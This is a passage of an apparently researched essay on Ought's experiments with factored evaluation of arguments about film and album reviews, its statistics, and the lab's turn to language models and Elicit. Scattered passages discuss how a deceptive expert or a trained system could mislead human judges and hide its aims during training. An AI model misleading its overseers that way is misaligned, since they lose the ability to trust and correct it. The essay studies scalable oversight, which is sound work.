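Asking for the whole argument at the start prevents the malicious expert from changing his argument during the game. Irving and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in a test where computer programs debated pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, also a program, saw only six pixels of each picture, which the two players took turns revealing. With six random pixels, it could identify 59.4% of the digits. The honest player won 74.4% of debates when the liar could change which digit he was arguing for, and 88.9% when he had to name it in advance. However, the liar had to commit only to a digit, not to an entire argument. In Ought's game, somebody would also have to check the complete arguments, and a thorough argument about a review could need as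 many judgments to check as the tree it replaced.

Ought decided that a few people should work on strategies full-time, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. Shah thought the difficulty showed how important it was to train the people who would supervise AI systems.

### Careless mistakes

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or accidentally picked the wrong answer, which could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to reduce such mistakes by ensembling, starting with a simple method: several people do the same task and vote on the answer.

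Voting can help a lot in a large tree. Suppose each judge asks three questions and there are three levels below the root, which gives 40 judgments. If every judgment has to be right and each is wrong 5% of the time, the group succeeds in only 13% of games. With three people voting on each judgment, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, and the group succeeds in 75% of games. But voting triples the number of judgments to 120, and the trees were already too large to finish.

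The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, which is reasonable if one of them was tired or clicked on the wrong answer. But if the malicious expert has found a quotation that seems to mean the opposite of what the reviewer intended, all three people will read the same misleading words and may make the same mistake. Voting would then make the group more consistent without correcting the mistake.

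In June, Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year on whether the method could work, at least for limited sets of questions. In October, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reviews. It gave no figures for how often judges chose the honest answer, so it is unclear how far the results fell short of that. Shah saw distinct progress since the previous update but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to draw any big conclusions from.

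Ought decided to stop relying on participants to find strategies by playing the game. Its staff would design strategies that should work for other kinds of question too, then test whether people could carry them out, starting with trees only one layer deep. It had also assembled a board of ten academics to review its experiments.

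## Judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time, January 2020

In its next experiment, Ought followed its October 2019 plan to have staff design a strategy and test it on very small trees. Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Evans, Byun and Stuhlmüller did the research, which Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) described the goal as learning whether amplification, debate and related approaches to alignment are viable.

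The strategy resembled Factored Justification, one of the four that Ought had listed in October, in which an expert sets out a complete argument at the start. Each judge now saw one step of an argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, instead of asking questions. This avoided two of the main problems with the album review game. Nobody had to think of useful subquestions about a text they hadn't seen, and no tree could take months while people waited for one another, because all the steps were ready to judge at once.

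The test was also narrower, because an expert who had read the whole review divided each argument into pieces. It could show whether people can check those pieces, but not whether they can work out which ones need checking.

### Claims, quotes and rebuttals

Each trial began with a randomly chosen review from film critic Roger Ebert's website, which also publishes other critics. An expert read the review and wrote a root claim about it, which she had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." She then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotes from the review, whether or not she believed it.

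A second expert read the same review and chose rebuttal quotes to undermine each step. These might show that the review did not support the claim or one of its subclaims, or that the first expert had taken a quote out of context. If the root claim was false, the first expert corresponded to the malicious expert in the earlier game and the second to the honest one. If the root claim was true, the roles were reversed.

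Ought called the result a claim tree and prepared three versions of each:

- Depth 0 was the root claim alone.
- Depth 1 added quotes that supported the root claim and quotes that rebutted it.
- Depth 2 put subclaims between the root claim and the quotes. Each subclaim had its own supporting quotes, and there were rebuttal quotes for every step.

A depth-2 tree with four subclaims has five steps. In four of them, a judge sees one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and answers "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" In the fifth, a judge sees the root claim, the four subclaims and a rebuttal, and estimates how likely the root claim would be if every subclaim were true. She can do this without knowing what the other judges thought of the subclaims. Each judge gives a number from 0% to 100% and a written explanation.

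At depth 1, a judge saw 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttal quotes, about 70 words in total. A whole review might have 5,000 characters. Judges who used subclaims to evaluate a root claim could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals.

### When a tree passes

At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their judgments by sorting them and taking a chosen percentile. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, which is a quarter of the way along the three gaps between the answers. The 50th percentile is the median. Lower percentiles give more weight to the sceptical judges.

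A step passed if this combined judgment was above a chosen threshold, and a tree passed only if all its steps did. Ought counted the root claim as true if the tree passed and false otherwise.

The following tree uses a false claim from the experiment that Ought had simplified, but the judgments are invented. The root claim is that a reviewer is glad that a film's political statement reached a global audience even though China had banned the film.

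| Step | Four judgments (invented) | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes show that the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| Quotes show that the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism | 60, 60, 70, 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Quotes show that the reviewer describes its politically charged reception | 80, 85, 90, 95 | 83.75 | 80.15 |
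| Quotes show that the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban | 70, 80, 90, 95 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
| The four subclaims together show that the root claim is true | 20, 70, 80, 90 | 57.5 | 21.5 |

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the weakest step scores 57.5% and the tree passes. The group accepts a false claim, although one judge saw that something was wrong with the last step. With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, the last step scores 21.5% and the tree fails, so that judge's doubt alone is enough to reject the claim. It would also be enough to reject a true claim that she had misread.

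Looking only at the weakest step also means small doubts don't add up. Suppose everyone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance of holding. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The tree would still pass at a threshold of 50%, or even 75%. A long argument whose steps are all slightly doubtful can therefore do better under this rule than it should.

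### The results at each depth

Ought built 51 claim trees, each about a different review. In 49 of them every step had at least four judgments, and Ought said it restricted its analysis to these. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 false. Participants gave 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps altogether, an average of 4.2, so a typical tree had three subclaims. The average step received seven or eight judgments at depths 1 and 2, and about 17 at depth 0. (Ought's own figure for depth 0 is 18.86, but 826 divided by 49 is 16.86.)

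The judges at depth 0 tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence, for instance because true claims sounded more natural. They couldn't, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right, a little worse than chance. If judges did better at the other depths, the arguments were the reason.

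Ought most wanted to avoid accepting false claims, because each false claim accepted in training would reward a system for misleading its judges. For each depth, Ought therefore searched for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that the group accepts) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80%. Accuracy is the share of all claims that the group judges correctly.

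| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted (true positives) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected (false negatives) | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted (false positives) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected (true negatives) | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
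| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Someone who answered "false" every time would have an accuracy of 0.51. At depth 2 they would get 25 of the 49 claims right, while the judges got 34. The judges got nine more right because they accepted ten true claims and only one false one. They were therefore useful but mostly cautious, rejecting 38 of the 49 claims, including more than half of the true ones.

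Rejecting so many true claims would be a problem in training, because a system rewarded according to these judgments would learn to avoid true answers that are hard to support with a few short quotes. The precision of 0.91 also depends on about half of the claims being true. The judges accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones. If only one claim in ten were true, the same rates would give a precision of 0.54, so nearly half of the accepted claims would be false. The 4% is based on a single tree out of 25, so the real rate could plausibly be as high as 20%.

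The table's counts are also inconsistent. They add up to 49 trees for depth 2, but to 51 each for depths 0 and 1, with 25 true and 26 false claims. Ought seems to have left in the two trees it meant to exclude. Without them, the judges at depth 1 would have been right about 31 to 33 of 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.63 to 0.67, depending on whether they had judged the extra two correctly. This doesn't change the overall picture, but it matters for comparing depth 1 with depth 2, because their results are close.

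### Choosing the settings afterwards

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. There are about 10,000 combinations of whole-number percentiles and thresholds, and some will fit any given set of 49 trees better than they would fit a new set.

The depth-0 results give an idea of how much picking a favourable setting can raise the scores. These judges had no evidence and did no better than chance, yet the best setting gave them perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55. The precision was perfect because only two claims passed and both happened to be true. Ought could also pick a favourable setting at depth 2, so the 0.69 is probably too high as well.

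Results at other settings were much worse. Ought reported precision, recall and accuracy for three more settings at depth 2. The numbers of accepted claims in the last three rows below follow from those rounded figures:

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
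| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, which might have seemed a natural choice beforehand, accepts nearly a third of the false claims and gets only four more claims right than answering "false" every time. When Ought looked at individual mistakes at this setting, it counted nine false positives instead of eight. Nine would make both precision and accuracy 0.57, not the reported 0.60 and 0.59. The counts might differ because one tree's weakest step scored exactly 50%, and Ought treated it as passing in one place and failing in the other.

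Settings with similar accuracy can also behave very differently. Ought reported that, at the 25th percentile, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, but only one tree for a true claim did. A threshold of 25% would therefore have an accuracy of 0.65, almost as good as that of the best setting, even though it would accept 16 of the 25 false claims along with 23 of the 24 true ones.

Some of the judges' success is probably real. Participants generally gave true claims higher estimates than false ones. If Ought had fixed the best setting for depth 2 in advance, and the judgments had been unrelated to the truth, a result at least as lopsided as ten true claims and one false one would have occurred less than once in 500 experiments. Ought searched through thousands of settings, which makes this figure too optimistic, but the search can hardly have produced the whole difference. The data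 support Ought's modest conclusion that judging one step at a time can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but not any particular figure for how often it does so.

Ought had set a threshold before the experiment, based on earlier work, but decided that comparing against it was not helpful because the set-up had changed too much. Ought could also have got a fairer estimate by choosing the setting on half of the trees and reporting the results for the other half, though with about 25 trees in each half the estimate would have been rough. Ought released the full dataset, so anyone could do this calculation.

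### One sceptic among thirty judges

The results depended so much on the settings because judges who looked at the same claim and quotes often gave very different answers. Ought had expected to need several judges per step, but only to smooth out occasional mistakes.

The judges also tended to believe the claims. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everybody, but there was no false claim that everybody found obviously false. The experts also thought their false claims were more clearly false than the judges did, perhaps because someone who has read the whole review struggles to imagine how convincing a few quotes can be without it.

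When judges are trusting, averaging their judgments accepts too many false claims. Using the 1st percentile corrects for this because the score then depends almost entirely on the most sceptical judge. A step with seven or eight judgments scores only slightly above the lowest of them. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments in total, so it passed, roughly, only if none of them was below 23%.

This rule can turn a small difference between individual judgments into a large difference between trees. If judges work independently and each has a 1 in 37 chance of giving a step in a true claim's tree less than 23%, then 42% of the true claims pass, as in the experiment. If the chance is 1 in 10 for the steps of a false claim, only about 3% of the false claims pass. These rates are only an illustration, because real judges' doubts would have clustered on the weakest steps. But they show that individual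 judges could produce the results without being good at spotting false claims, as long as false claims made them very sceptical somewhat more often than true ones did.

A veto helps against a malicious expert arguing for a false claim, because he has to convince every judge. But when the claim is true, one judge's mistake is enough to defeat it. A majority vote would protect true claims from a single careless judge, but it would also overrule a lone judge who noticed what the others had missed.

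A veto also makes the number of judges important. A step with 12 judgments is more likely to include a very low one than a step with four, even if the argument is equally good. Ought required at least four judgments per step but let the number vary, because it had to give participants a steady supply of work and preferred to collect more data when it could. If the false claims received more judgments, some of them may have failed for that reason alone.

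Ought thought the judges disagreed because it had not made the task clear enough, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That would help show whether judges disagree because they understand "how likely" differently or because a few quotes without context permit different readings. Practice and clearer instructions could bring judges closer together if the problem is how they understand "how likely", but better instructions would help much less if the quotes themselves might be read in different ways.

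### Little gain from a second level

Christiano's scheme depends on larger trees doing better than smaller ones, but this experiment showed no clear gain from an extra level of subclaims. Judges were right on 34 of 49 claims at depth 2 and roughly 31 to 33 at depth 1. Ought wrote that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly, and considered this one of the most interesting questions to follow up.

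Several features of the experiment should have favoured depth 2. Ought had told the experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Some judges at depth 2 could read 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was standard phrases that carried no information. Depth-2 trees also received more than four times as many judgments. A fair comparison would give both versions the same total number of judgments, to show whether adding a second level is a better use of people's time than asking more people about the first.

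The arguments may also have been too small for the difference to show. If one or two quotes can settle a claim, subclaims add little except more chances for error. Ought acknowledged that its claims were close to the text, because claims that needed longer chains of inference would not have fit into such small trees. A claim that no 200-character quote can support would be a better test, since depth 1 should then fail.

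The experiment also had no group of judges who saw a whole tree at once, as judges usually do in debate. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many mistakes came from dividing up the argument.

### Who wrote the claims, and who had seen them before

Ought's employees wrote the claims and the trees. They knew what the experiment was for, and whoever chose a claim also wrote the argument for it. Ought did not believe that its results applied to a broad range of claims. It saw the mediocre results as some evidence that its staff had not picked an especially convenient set. But the set could still have been convenient, because judges might have done even worse on claims from people who had no interest in whether the method worked.

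Another possible source of bias is that untrained experts might, as Ought noted, be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. Judges could then have rejected false claims because the arguments for them were clumsy. A system that practised deceiving judges over millions of attempts would not be clumsy, so judges' success against these experts may be weak evidence that they would succeed against such a system.

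The judges' isolation was also incomplete. Ought had a limited number of participants, and many judged several steps of the same tree. Someone who had already read quotes for one subclaim might use them when judging another, which would defeat the purpose of showing people one step at a time. Ought took three precautions. It avoided assigning people to the same tree where possible, it asked participants whether earlier steps had influenced them and discarded their judgments if they said yes, and it showed each person only the depth-1 or the depth-2 version of a tree. The second precaution would have missed any influence that participants didn't notice.

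Ought also changed the judges' instructions slightly while collecting data, partly to tell them how to deal with this problem. It did not think the changes had meaningfully affected the results, but it wanted to settle more of these details before the next experiment.

### When a short quote misleads

Ought went through the mistakes one by one at the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Many of the false claims that passed had the same structure. The review, t, contains a short quote, q, that seems to support the false claim S:

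P(S | q) > 0.6

But the rest of the review explains the quote away:

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A reader who sees only the quote thinks the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, while someone who reads the whole review puts it below 10%. The second expert can correct the judge only if the explanation fits in a short rebuttal. Sometimes a 300-character quote would have been enough, but the limit was 200. In other cases the relevant context was spread throughout the review.

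In Ought's simplified version, one claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and referred to "slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, but a judge who sees only these quotes can easily take "kids" literally.

Several statements in the review suggest that the group's members are older, but no short passage says so directly. The review's description of one member as a former aid worker who trained at Stanford is short enough for a rebuttal, but a judge could suppose that he is the only adult in a group of teenagers.

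A small calculation shows why spreading out the context matters so much. A probability of 60% means odds of 3 to 2. Suppose the review contains four hints that the activists are not in high school, and each independently halves the odds. Someone who reads all four ends up at about 9%. If the rebuttal has room for only one, the judge is still at 43%, and with two she is at 27%. The expert has access to every hint and none is hard to understand, but the judge goes wrong because no single step has room for enough of them.

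More subclaims could help here. Four judges could each assess one hint about the activists' ages, and a fifth could combine their conclusions. But in this experiment only the expert arguing for the claim could write subclaims, and when the claim was false, that expert had a reason to leave the hints out.

### When the evidence is missing

The claim about the banned film shows a different kind of mistake. The judges overlooked a gap between the claim and its four subclaims. The subclaims establish that the reviewer wrote about the film's politics and was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited about the spread of its political statement. According to Ought, he was instead pleased that people could see the film's artistic treatment of history.

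The second expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review as rebuttals, and no quote can show that the reviewer never wrote something. The right reply would have been a sentence of the expert's own, such as "None of these subclaims says which aspect of the film he was glad to see distributed".

This mistake is weaker evidence against dividing up arguments than the one about the activists, where the judge could have reasoned perfectly and still been wrong. Here, the judge of the last step had the root claim and all four subclaims in front of her, and those were all she needed to see, without reading the review, that they didn't fit together.

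Ought found that missing evidence of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false positives. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight, and seven trees had both problems. The two are closely related because missing evidence is harder to notice when a step requires the judge to weigh several subclaims, a rebuttal and the exact wording of a claim. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three of the nine, and badly chosen rebuttals to two. In another three, Ought concluded that the root claim was not necessarily false.

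### Why true claims failed

At the same setting, Ought counted 12 true claims that the judges rejected, although its table of reasons lists only 11 trees. The most common reason, which applied to six trees, was that the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotes may not convey the overall effect.

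Ought gave the example of a review of a film about a woman called Ruth. One paragraph lists what she has to put up with: she looks after an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck in traffic near a man whose truck is belching smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. Ought thought the paragraph as a whole was positive about the film, although no single sentence said much about the film's quality. But later in the review the critic writes that the film is worth seeing, so an expert could have supported the claim that he liked it with one quote. This makes the example weaker than it looks. Claims about tone or style are harder to support with one quote, because critics often don't state them directly.

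The experts' own mistakes were at least as important, contributing to 8 of the 12 rejections. Some experts left out clear evidence, some wrote vague claims, and some wrote subclaims that were more specific than the argument needed. Under the weakest-step rule, an overly specific subclaim can make the whole tree fail. For example, an argument may need only the claim that the critic admired the photography. If the expert writes instead that he admired the lighting in the final scene, a judge may reject that detail.

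In five of the trees, it was ambiguous whether the root claim was true. Three of the false positives also had doubtful claims, so the answer key may have been wrong in eight of the 21 mistakes. The key relied on the judgment of the expert who wrote the claim. Ought looked for such problems only in the trees that the judges got wrong, so there may have been more doubtful claims among those they got right. Correcting the key could therefore raise or lower the accuracy.

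Ought named 11 rejected trees and gave indirect evidence as the only reason for just one of them. The other ten involved a mistake by the expert, an ambiguous root claim, or both. Most of the rejections of true claims at this setting may therefore have been avoidable without changing the basic method. The false positives look more serious, because in most of them the judges failed to notice what was missing.

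### Fixes that nobody tried

Ought proposed a remedy for each kind of mistake. Several people could check each root claim before anyone built a tree for it, which would remove most of the ambiguous claims. Experts could get more feedback while they wrote. Judges could get better instructions and more practice, especially in noticing missing evidence and dealing with figurative language.

The most important change was to let the second expert make his own claims instead of giving only quotes. For the banned film, he could then have described the gap, and a judge could have confirmed it by reading the four subclaims. For the activists, he could have claimed that they are adults and supported this with several quotes from different parts of the review.

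This would also let a malicious expert argue against a true claim by describing a gap that doesn't exist or doesn't matter. Ought therefore wanted each rebuttal to have supporting quotes and a rebuttal of its own. But somebody would then have to judge those too, and the trees would start to grow as they had in the game with album reviews.

Ought's other main remedy was to split complex steps into simpler ones and add levels for indirect evidence, which would also enlarge the trees by making them deeper. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree, and that the method would eventually work for whole collections of books.

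The weakest-step rule makes deep trees hard to pass. If every claim splits into about three subclaims, as in the experiment, a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. At depth 2, the best setting accepted 42% of true claims, which corresponds to each step passing about 81% of the time if the steps are independent. At that rate, practically no tree with 121 steps would pass. Each step would have to pass 99.3% of the time to keep acceptance of true claims at 42%. Simpler steps should be easier to judge, so the pass rate would probably rise with depth, but nobody knows whether it would rise that far. A rule that let strong evidence in one branch make up for a weak step in another would reject fewer true claims, but it would also give a malicious expert more places to hide a false step.

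Ought had not tried any of these remedies when it published the results, and wrote that it couldn't be confident they would work. It had already ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, as it later explained.

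## Why Ought turned to language models, 2019–2026

While participants judged album reviews in 2019, Ought also studied how soon machines could take over their work. Saunders led this research, which used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. Language models learn to predict how a text continues. In an example that Byun and Stuhlmüller gave later, GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, gives "cat" a 12% probability of following "The dog chased the" and "man" a 6% probability. A model can learn to split questions in the same way, by predicting the subquestions that follow each question in a text.

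### Splitting questions with GPT-2

One project used Complex Web Questions, a collection of questions that need more than one lookup, such as which role the actress who played Martha Alston has in *Finding Nemo*. Answering that question requires identifying the actress and then finding her part in the film. Ought's system used GPT-2 to break each question into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. In October 2019 Ought reported that the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought did not report how many of the failures came from bad subquestions and how many from the search, or how well a system would do without splitting the questions, so it is hard to tell from this figure whether splitting helped.

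For the other project, Ought wrote its own questions about quantities, such as the weight of all the world's beards. GPT-2 could learn to split these only when the examples had a rigid format:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How many cells are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog? |
| Formalisation | number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
| A1 | volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
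| A2 | volume of a cell in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog |
| Aggregation | A1 / A2 |

The model's steps matched a person's 15% of the time on questions that Ought had kept out of the training data. More of its steps were probably usable, since a different step, such as dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell, would work just as well. Ought considered both projects weak initial evidence that training language models to split questions might be promising.

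It also wanted to estimate how many examples people would have to write before a model could replace them. Joel Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that a model's prediction error often follows a power law in the number of training examples, D:

error = c × D^(−β)

Each halving of the error then multiplies the data needed by the same factor, k = 2^(1/β). If k is 10, a model trained on 1,000 examples needs 10,000 to halve its error and 100,000 to halve it again. Ought found the same pattern when it trained small models to split questions, and it chose the format in the frog example partly by comparing k for different kinds of estimation question. Ought did not publish an estimate of how much data it would need to automate its participants' work.

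### From forecasting to literature reviews

In a 2020 forum comment, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit to automate reasoning in judgmental forecasting. Such forecasts rely on people's judgment because there is too little data to extrapolate from, as when predicting what SpaceX will be worth in 2030. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) describes a tool in which users did most of the thinking. They broke a question into parts, gave probabilities for different ranges and wrote down their reasons, while Elicit drew the resulting curve and calculated what else their numbers implied. Ought hoped that language models would eventually suggest a complete breakdown of a question for the user to accept or reject.

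OpenAI had released GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, about four months earlier. It was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 and could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. Byun and Stuhlmüller illustrated the difference with a prompt that contains two definitions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a third definition, "A person or thing that precipitates an event or change". GPT-3 continued with "Catalyst", and GPT-2 with "A firestorm later". Ought could now try out a new subtask by writing a prompt, whereas in 2019 it had needed to collect a dataset for each kind of question.

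Ought first added GPT-3 to Elicit to help forecasters with the early steps of their work, as jungofthewon announced for Ought on LessWrong. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 Latent Space podcast interview with both founders of Elicit, Byun said the focus moved because forecasters struggled more with the research behind their beliefs than with turning those beliefs into probabilities. Ought then put up a vague web page for a research assistant and asked people who signed up what they wanted. Most wanted help with literature reviews. According to Ought, by August 2022 it had spent a year building Elicit to help with them.

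Byun also recalled in the interview that Ought decided at the start of 2021 to build a product. Ought's posts show that people were already using Elicit for forecasting in 2020, so she may have meant the research assistant.

### Why the human experiments stopped

Ought does not seem to have published a full account of why it stopped. The posts on its *Updates* page go from the film-review experiment to a fundraising announcement and then to forecasting. Wei Dai commented on the LessWrong post where Evans had announced the film-review results. He asked whether this was the last update, since the results did not seem conclusive and the further experiments Ought had mentioned had not appeared. He also asked what this implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition. Nobody replied there, and the post has no other comments.

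Ought gave its most detailed explanation in August 2022, when it answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. It wrote that choosing a task for the experiments had been about as hard as choosing a method or carrying it out properly. It could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good reason to prefer one. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have been a better test. Its findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task, so it doubted that they would hold for systems people actually used. A product would supply tasks that somebody already wanted done.

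This fits the record of the experiments, in which many strategies worked only for Pitchfork reviews and judges disagreed for reasons that Ought could not separate. The founders also had more positive reasons. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as "the natural continuation" of the work with human participants, now that models could do some of it. He told Latent Space that Ought could have run the same experiments with models in 2017 if suitable ones had existed. Byun added that research affects people only if somebody else puts it into a product, so building one themselves seemed more direct. In October 2019, while the experiments were still running, Ought had already written that it planned to automate its participants' work and build a platform for answering questions.

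These reasons better explain why Ought wanted to build Elicit than why it stopped the experiments when it did. GPT-3 can't have prompted Ought to stop, because it came out about six months later.

Cost may also have been a reason. In its October 2020 post, Ought wrote that "human work is too expensive", but it was explaining why people could not provide good reasoning for everyone who might want it. The experiments themselves were fairly cheap. At 150 hours a week and $25 an hour, participants cost $3,750 a week, or just under $200,000 a year, while Ought announced $3.8 million in donations in 2020.

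Larger trees would have been slow, however. Repeating the film-review experiment with 49 trees of the depth Ought hoped for, each with 121 steps and seven or eight judgments per step, would have required about 44,000 judgments. At five minutes each, they would have taken 3,700 hours, or nearly six months of all the participants' time, and cost about $93,000. Ought could have afforded this, but it had not yet got reliable results from trees with four or five steps. It may have seen little point in paying for larger trees before the small ones worked, though it never gave this as a reason.

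### Checking the process as well as the result

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which gave a new argument for dividing up the work of AI systems. It distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers train as a whole according to how good the final results look, from process-based systems, which developers build from steps that people can understand and then supervise step by step. Ought called factored cognition a prerequisite for the process-based approach, because people can supervise a model's reasoning more easily when it is broken into explicit steps.

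In the August 2022 discussion, Ought gave the example of a user who wants to know whether a medical trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received the treatment. Elicit could split this into one question about each group. It could then split the question about participants into smaller ones: whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs of the paper mention one, and finally whether a particular paragraph states that there was one. A model can answer this last question with a quotation and a level of confidence, and a person can check the answer in seconds.

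Ought argued on safety grounds that developers can't use ratings of final answers to tell a system with the right aims from one that behaves well only during training. If they instead combine small models that each do a narrow task, and don't train them together for the final result, each model is less able to hide what it is doing and is easier to test.

A participant in the discussion objected that the small models might be misaligned, and that a collection of them might become very good at pursuing something nobody wanted. Ought replied that smaller models and more clearly specified tasks would reduce the risk. It did not expect to avoid training for final results entirely, but thought that doing less of it would help. This reply addresses the worry about the small models better than the worry about the whole collection, since judges in the film-review experiment had accepted every step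 of some arguments for false claims.

Process supervision avoids one weakness of Christiano's original scheme, in which distillation discards the tree. Elicit kept the steps and ran them each time a user asked a question. This required many more calls to models, and Ought listed distillation among the ways it might later reduce the number of calls.

### Finding the placebo in a medical trial

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) described how Ought built such systems. A developer first splits a task into a few steps and runs them on examples with known answers. She then looks for the step that caused each mistake and improves it, perhaps by dividing it further. Then she repeats the process.

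To find the faulty step, she uses the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, which Ought released in 2022. ICE records the inputs and outputs of each step of a program, including the exact prompts and the model's replies, and displays the steps as a tree. It can handle thousands of calls and, unlike Patchwork, always shows which text an answer was based on.

In one case study, the program had to decide whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. Elicit's existing method used a small model to pick the most relevant paragraph of the paper, then passed that paragraph to a version of GPT-3. It classified 34 of 48 trials correctly. The 14 trials it got wrong all used a placebo, and in each case the small model had missed the paragraph that stated this most clearly.

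Stuhlmüller, who ran this case study, noticed that he usually looked for two things himself: whether one of the groups in the trial sounded like a placebo group, and what individual paragraphs said about a placebo. The new program did both:

1. It found and described the groups in the trial, then asked whether any of them seemed to have received a placebo and whether participants could tell which group they were in.
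2. It asked of every paragraph whether it indicated that there was a placebo, and combined the answers.
3. It answered yes if at least one of these methods said yes and the other didn't contradict it.

In a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin, for example, the first method correctly found a placebo group. But the model then answered that participants could tell which group they were in, although the description it was given said that the placebo came in an identical bottle. The first method therefore returned "unclear". The second method found a paragraph saying that the placebo had the same liquid and label as the medicine, so the final answer was yes. A developer reading the trace can see which step failed, even though the program got the right answer.

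| Method | Classification (48 trials) | Description (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit's existing method | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final program | 98% | 65% |
| Search for keywords | 94% | 10% |

Almost all the improvement in classification came from asking about every paragraph. The step that looked at the groups copied more of a person's reasoning but added little. A search for words like "open-label" and "placebo", which needs no language model, also got 45 trials right, two fewer than the final program. The improvement in describing the placebo, from 5 to 13 of 20 trials, is therefore better evidence for the method, though the sample is small. The relevant details were often scattered through the paper, and the new program collected several paragraphs before it answered.

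The comparison with a single prompt does not show that dividing a paper works better than reading it whole, because the model could handle only 4,096 tokens at once (about 3,000 words, including its answer) and many papers are longer.

The other case studies had similar gains. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on how well participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers on language processing. Some of these gains came from changes other than finer division. In the first task, choosing paragraphs better raised accuracy to 61%, and showing the model examples of good answers raised it to 70%.

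### What changed when models did the work

Language models removed several practical problems. A program can call a model hundreds of times without waiting for anybody to log in, whereas one of Ought's trees had gone on for two months without an answer. Each call starts with only the prompt and what the model learned in training, so the model can't remember other steps of the same tree, as some participants could. Ought had also had to impose a limit on how much people could read, but models had a built-in limit.

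But the new work no longer tested some of the hardest parts of the original question. In *Iterated Decomposition*, a developer who had the right answers designed the steps, and the models only occasionally chose what to do next. The work also included no malicious expert looking for a step that would fail.

Language models also made it possible to avoid the problem of concepts that take weeks to learn, because a model can use what it learned in training on every call. But nobody has divided that learning into small pieces, and it happened inside the model in a form that people can't easily inspect.

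In 2021 the founders built a feature called composite tasks to have models divide up open-ended questions. GPT-3 suggested research questions and then broke each one into subquestions, similar to the trees in Mosaic. Byun told Latent Space that the feature "didn't work" and was "kind of overwhelming".

Once models could read a whole paper, dividing it up became less necessary. Byun said in 2024 that longer prompts had led Elicit to shift its attention from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. A user knows where an answer came from if the model read only one paragraph, but if it read the whole paper, Elicit has to find the supporting passages afterwards. Ought had made a similar shift from tasks to evaluation in its 2019 work with people.

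### Arguments for and against building a product

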